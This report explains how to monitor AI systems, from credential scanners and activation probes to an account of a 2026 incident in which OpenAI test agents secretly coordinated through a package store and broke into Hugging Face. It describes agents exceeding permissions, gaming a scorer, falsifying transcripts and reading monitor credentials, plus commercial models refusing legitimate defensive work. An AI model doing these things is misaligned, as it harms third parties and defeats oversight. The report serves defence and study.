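Similar patterns can detect credentials, meaning passwords and the access keys that programs use. Many providers begin their keys with fixed letters, which makes those keys easy to find. For other keys, a scanner can look for long strings without any regular pattern, though it will also flag harmless file identifiers. These methods can't distinguish a password that is an ordinary word from the same word in normal text. A company can also plant a fake key in its private files and raise an alarm the first time it appears in a reply, since no legitimate reply would contain it.

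None of these scanners would have recognised the fault that hit ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces it to a bug in an open-source library that the company used to fetch user information from a cache. The server kept a pool of connections to the cache and reused each one for many users. In simplified form, with invented names, this is what happened:

1. The server asked for Anna's data over one of the connections.
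2. It cancelled the request after sending it but before collecting the answer.
3. The connection went back into the pool with Anna's data still waiting in it.
4. The server used the same connection to ask for Ben's data, and received Anna's.

Usually the data were the wrong type for Ben's request, so he got an error message. When the type matched, ChatGPT showed him Anna's data as if they were his.

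At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused many more cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's conversations. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active over the next nine hours, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes very few of them had their data shown to someone else. The company took ChatGPT offline that day.

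The error was showing data to the wrong user. A content classifier would have found nothing wrong with a conversation title, and a scanner would have found a name and an address on an account page, where they belong. A program can catch the error with one comparison. Each record carries its owner's identity, and before the server displays the record, the program compares that identity with the logged-in user's. If they differ, it withholds the record and raises an alarm.

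OpenAI added such a check on the data from its cache. It also sent the library's maintainers a patch for the bug, searched its logs for messages that had reached the wrong user, and improved its logging to confirm that the leak had stopped.

Like the telephone exchange's audits, an ownership check applies an exact rule and needs no reference data, but it does need an independent source for the user's identity. If the server fetched the identity over the same faulty connection, it might get Anna's identity along with her data, and the check would find a match.

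An ordinary error counter might have helped too. Most of the mix-ups ended in an error message, so errors probably rose soon after 1 a.m. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed the rise, or what first revealed the leak.

Ownership checks work on records, but a language model can separate data from their record. If it reads two customers' files and writes a summary, no sentence in the summary is labelled with the owner of its data. A model can also repeat personal details that it memorised in training. In these cases, a company has to rely on scanners or keep the data away from the model.

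In a more recent leak, an internal AI agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before the company caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. They don't explain how it happened, so it is unclear whether an ownership check would have prevented it.

### When the large model changes

An ownership check still works after the company replaces the model, because it doesn't depend on the model. A separate classifier usually still works too, because it reads text. A probe depends on the exact meaning of the model's activations, which further training can change.

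Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes on the updated versions. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a big drop in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused a big drop in about 45%.

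How often big drops occurred also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of cases with a probe for personal data had a big drop, compared with 8% for a probe that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. A company that relies on a personal-data probe should therefore check it first after an update.

These percentages include many similar probes on different layers of the same two fairly small models, so they do not predict results for a commercial system. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in another model. Its probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC after fine-tuning on refusals, and quantization alone did no comparable damage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on models still in training fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps.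 A company that releases a newly trained model every few hours, as Cursor does, would have to check its probes at every release.

Fine-tuning usually leaves the information a probe needs in the model's activations. New probes that Duan fitted to the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Realignment, a repair that takes less work, runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a conversion between the two sets of activations, leaving the probe unchanged. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, but success required only recovering half of the lost AUC or bringing the AUC above 0.70.

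Updating a language model can also change a probe's false alarm rate sharply at a fixed threshold, even when its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a false alarm rate of 1% and then updated the model. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of these 11 comparisons.

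A probe's scores can all rise without changing its AUC, as with the sepsis model that doubled every risk. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 above the new average, so 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. If the probe were the first of two stages, it would then send 1.5 million of 10 million exchanges to the expensive classifier instead of 100,000, and the company would soon notice the extra cost. A fall in the false alarm rate is more dangerous, because the probe then probably misses more harmful exchanges and nobody complains.

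To correct this, the company runs a saved set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, this returned the false alarm rate to its target every time. The set has to be fairly large. With 1,000 prompts, only about ten score above the threshold, so the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

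The same prompts can show whether the threshold needs to change at all. Shire and Kim estimated the new false alarm rate from the average and spread of the prompts' scores. In a wider set of first-phase comparisons that covered more of the models' layers, this check flagged 92% of the updates that had at least doubled or halved the rate and 10% of the others. A rule based on AUC flagged only 2% of the damaging updates. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the drift detectors in Singh's experiment, flagged more of the damaging updates than the estimate did, but it also flagged almost half of the harmless ones.

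To measure how many harmful prompts the probe still detects, the company also needs labeled harmful examples. It already has some from fitting the original probe, and their labels remain valid because they describe the text, not the activations. Before each release, it can run these examples through the new model, measure the detection rate at the new threshold, and refit the probe if the rate has fallen.

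## AI agents that reached outside systems

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or access to a company's files. A classifier that looks for dangerous text can miss the harm an agent does, because the harm may come from the files it copies, the computers it contacts or the programs it leaves running. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of most of what the agents did, and some of its alarms had gone off weeks earlier, but it did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

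### What a watchdog can record

Most of the useful measurements are simple counts and lists:

| Record | Simple check | Possible harmless cause of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent uses a tool that its task does not need | An unusual but valid approach |
| Files touched | It opens a file outside its own folder | Shared settings |
| Network destinations | It contacts an address that is not on an approved list | A new supplier of software |
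| Volume sent | More data leaves than the task requires | A large but legitimate upload |
| Repeated retries | The same step fails 20 times | A server is down |
| Messages between agents | Any message outside the approved channel | Notes an agent leaves for itself |
| Running tasks | A task passes its time limit | A difficult task |

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes agents that wrote notes into shared services during training, often as a kind of external memory. Other agents sometimes found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and began using the same place to cooperate. Because many of these notes are harmless, a watchdog that reports every one will raise many false alarms, but waiting until agents exchange messages means detecting cooperation only after it has begun.

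The source of a record also matters. An agent's transcript contains its reasoning and the commands it issued, so it is the easiest record to understand, but the agent writes much of it. A network log shows only that one machine contacted another and how much data passed between them. An agent can't change that log unless it has also broken into the machine that keeps it.

### Five permitted steps that add up to a leak

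Suppose a company asks an agent for a chart of late deliveries. The agent may read the customer list, create files, search the web and upload files to public sites. Here is an invented trace (the list of an agent's actions in order):

| Step | Action | Permitted by itself | Private data read so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the web for a charting program | Yes | No |
| 2 | Opens the customer list | Yes | Yes |
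| 3 | Compresses 40,000 rows into one file | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Runs the charting program, which fails six times | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Uploads the file to a public help forum and asks what is wrong with it | Yes | Yes |

A watchdog that checks each step against the list of permissions detects no violation, although the customers' details are now public. To catch the leak, it only needs to record whether the agent has opened private data. It sets a flag when this happens at step 2 and raises an alarm if the agent uploads anything while the flag is set, so it would still allow an upload at step 1, before the agent had opened the data.

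This rule ignores the content of the upload, so it raises an alarm even if the agent compresses or encrypts the file. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, encrypted a private archive and split it into five parts before uploading it to a public page. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs for stolen secrets found only a quarter of what investigators recovered after working out the encoding. But the rule also raises a false alarm when an agent reads the customer list and then uploads something unrelated.

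Two agents together can evade a watchdog that checks each agent's trace for a forbidden sequence, such as reading the customer list and then uploading it. One agent reads the list and copies it to a shared folder, and another, which has never opened the list, uploads the copy. Neither trace contains the forbidden sequence. The watchdog could mark the folder as private and flag every agent that reads from it, but if 1,000 agents use the folder, all of them may soon be flagged, and every upload will then set off an alarm. If the agents have no reason to share anything, it is simpler to raise an alarm the first time one of them leaves something for another.

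### A message board in a package store

On 8 July, OpenAI started tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same package store, a program called Artifactory, and some of them began leaving messages for each other there.

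Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the agents' joint effort to trick the program that scored their tests.

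That is an average of more than 500 messages an hour in a service meant for distributing software. A watchdog could have counted the new entries that agents created in the store and compared the count with that of a normal day. Ordinary installations may also add entries, so the threshold would have to be above zero, but more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one.

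Reading a random sample of transcripts might also have worked. If there were 40,000 agents, 3% of them used the board, and a sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from an agent that did. In the first few hours, though, only about 50 agents had found the board, and a sample that size would probably have missed them. Harmful chatbot conversations are usually far too rare to find this way.

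Most of the agents that joined the board were stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join if OpenAI let them work for longer. A time limit, the same check that finds an abandoned job in a queue, would have flagged many of the agents that joined. A reviewer could then have read their transcripts first, although exceeding the limit wouldn't have shown that they were doing anything wrong.

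### Weeks of warnings

Agents had used a message board before the one in July. On 12 May, an agent posted a request for a missing file in the store, and others found it and replied. By 26 May, agents were using the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access, but the board stayed in use.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for ways to connect to them. The staff on call correctly traced the activity to the test. They also saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other machines. They advised that the test did not have to stop.

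The agents' activity then overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. An alarm the next day led responders to the unauthorised administrator accounts. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. People in two parts of the company had seen the message board, in May and in June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it at this point or realise what the communication meant.

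Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The failure to act on the June alarm is more troubling because the watchdog worked, a person reviewed the alarm, and the diagnosis was correct. OpenAI may have let the test continue because a port sweep does not look out of place in a hacking test, where the agent is supposed to behave like a hacker. A better check would determine whether the activity's target belongs to the test, regardless of how aggressive the activity is.

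A package store should contact only the public sites that supply packages, so an alarm on any other destination is easy to write. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents used the rebuilt store to open a public bug-tracking page. Such an alarm would have gone off then, 76 hours before the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers. The watchdog would have had to monitor the store's own connections as well as the agents', because the agents connected directly only to the store, which they were allowed to do.

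The rebuilt store had also refused three requests for outside addresses on 6 July. This is weak evidence, but a lower threshold makes sense in the days after a repair, much as the CUSUM chart restarts halfway to its alarm level.

### The next model learned from the fault

OpenAI was training new models while the early board was in use. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of one training run to 11 June. That run produced the "highly persistent" internal model that later did most of the damage. During training, the model had access to the store and could use messages that earlier agents had left.

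OpenAI later searched the reasoning recorded in millions of training and test runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for finding forbidden routes to an answer. In one of the runs behind the persistent model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system outside their task. The model had thus learned behaviour from a fault in the surrounding software, much as Composer learned to make broken tool calls at Cursor. Deleting the messages and repairing the store in July couldn't remove this behaviour, and agents built a new board within two days of the tests resuming.

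The training records also show that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. A watchdog that counted only the total would have missed this rise. Detecting it would have required a separate count of messages with files or credentials attached, which a simple program can recognise, at least when the agents don't encode them.

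### The alarm at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had its own watchdog programs. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's summary of its technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company reconstructed them largely from logs it retrieved from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. The early actions took place on that server. The agents entered Hugging Face itself on Saturday 11 July, the busiest day, with 44% of the actions.

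*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Failed attempts are a useful signal, but a single one looks like a typing error or an outdated password. The training organisation SANS describes the early probing as a series of low-confidence events, each too minor to escalate.

A CUSUM chart can add up such events. If each probe scores 2 on a scale of suspicion and the allowance is 1, the sum reaches an alarm level of 8 at the eighth probe, although no single probe comes near it. This works only if the chart groups the right events. Hugging Face's attacker worked from many short-lived machines, and if each machine made only three probes, a total for each machine would never pass 3. Totals for each target or each stolen credential would have grown much faster.

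Accounts differ on how well Hugging Face's monitoring system handled the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts, and says that correlating the signals revealed the break-in. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of defence produced signals, but nobody combined them during the attack because the system did not raise their severity. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system did correlate the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. All three accounts are compatible with a watchdog that had the evidence but did not alert anyone in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

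### How long detection took

An alarm about a separate problem led OpenAI to discover its own part in the attack. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool reported unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions. Agents in a later test were attacking OpenAI's own servers. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that they interfered with the tool, but a watchdog is no longer independent of the system it monitors if that system can get its credentials.

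The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

This table puts the delays together, along with the leak by an internal agent at Meta that Srikumar and Nguyen describe:

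| Event | Start | Who noticed, and when | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave messages in OpenAI's store | 12 May | A team at OpenAI, around 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| Agents take control of the store | 26 June | Monitoring tool, 27 June (port sweep only); responders after an outage, 5 July | About 1 day; 9 days |
| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store | 8 July | OpenAI's responders, 19 to 20 July | 11 to 12 days |
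| Agents enter Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | At most 2.5 days |
| The same intrusion, traced to OpenAI | 11 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| Meta's agent exposes user and company data | March | Meta | About 2 hours |

Hugging Face found the intrusion about a week before OpenAI, whose agents had caused it. OpenAI had better records, since it held the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face initially had only traces on its own servers, but nobody was checking the transcripts for intrusions. The table can't show a typical delay, because it includes only faults that somebody eventually found, and an agent that left no obvious damage might never appear in it.

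### Language models that read the transcripts

Simple rules on destinations, volumes and time limits can't detect an agent that stays within its permissions but plans to deceive the program that scores it, because only the agent's reasoning reveals the plan. OpenAI therefore uses language models to read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, along with its tool calls and sequences of actions.

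OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents in this way, but paid less attention to research tests, where the incident happened. It is now extending the monitors to training and tests of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every case in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alarms. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and it pages them at any hour in the most severe cases. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

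This reversal of the default may matter more than the new monitors. In June, the on-call staff knew the alarm was real, but the test continued. The new rule would have required them to pause it, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. On 19 July, staff following the same timetable would have paused the tests by about 13:00, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. However, every ambiguous alarm may interrupt an experiment, and a team that loses several days of work to false alarms will want to loosen the rule.

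OpenAI doesn't publish a false alarm rate for these monitors. It claims that the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One agent wrote, "We've found other agents!" when it found the board. But OpenAI ran the check on a known incident, after using hindsight to improve its searches. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen, mixed with many ordinary runs.

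The same caution applies to auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its ordinary safety classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. But the assignment was to exploit a weakness, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged a legitimate solution too and could not have distinguished the assigned hacking from the attack on Hugging Face.

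### Reading everything is expensive, and readers make mistakes

METR estimates that its investigation, which had about 1,300 transcripts, used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, or around $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring should cost much less, because METR also ran experiments and analyzed the same material for several purposes. But even at a tenth of that price, reading the transcripts of 40,000 agents would cost $1.2 million. A company can reduce the bill by using cheap checks to select which transcripts go to the expensive model, as in the two-stage classifiers for chatbots. The checks could sensibly flag any agent that runs past its time limit or writes to a shared store.

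The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". One of its classifiers was so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that METR merged the two categories in a chart. This confusion does little harm in a report about a past attack, but in a live monitor it could send an alarm to the wrong team or give it the wrong severity.

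A language model can also refuse to do the job. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, to analyse the attackers' commands. The models' safety rules blocked many of the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A simple counter has no safety rules that could block its work, but an operator who relies on a language model should test it beforehand on realistic attack data.

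METR found that agents had worked out how to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if the log accurately recorded a command that did something other than what it appeared to do. Either way, a monitor that reads only the transcript can be misled, and comparing the transcript with the network log would expose some of the differences.

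The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. But an automatic monitor is closer to a scorer than to a human reviewer, so the same tricks might work on it. A monitor from the same model family as the agent may also share the agent's blind spots. Neither company has published a measurement of how often agents and their monitors make the same mistake.

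Decoys avoid several of these problems. OpenAI is adding fake targets as tripwires, and SANS recommends fake credentials and package stores for the same purpose. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. If one had been a decoy, its first use would have alerted Hugging Face that someone was trying stolen credentials, a day before the break-in. A decoy like this, or a fake key in a company's private files, causes few false alarms but catches only an intruder who happens to use it.

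Engineers can't verify a language model by reading it, as they can a short rule, so they have to keep testing it. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work, much as Bell's engineers introduced faults into a telephone exchange to see whether it responded. These probes can measure how often the monitor misses misconduct that engineers thought to imitate. They reveal less about new kinds of misconduct, and before May few engineers would have thought to imitate a message board in a package store.

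OpenAI also intends to use models that judge alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) to discourage misconduct during training. This could reduce incidents, but it raises the same problem Cursor had with its rewards, because a model may learn to stop mentioning a forbidden plan in its reasoning and still carry it out. A record not used in training, such as the list of addresses that a package store contacts, would help show whether the behaviour had really changed.
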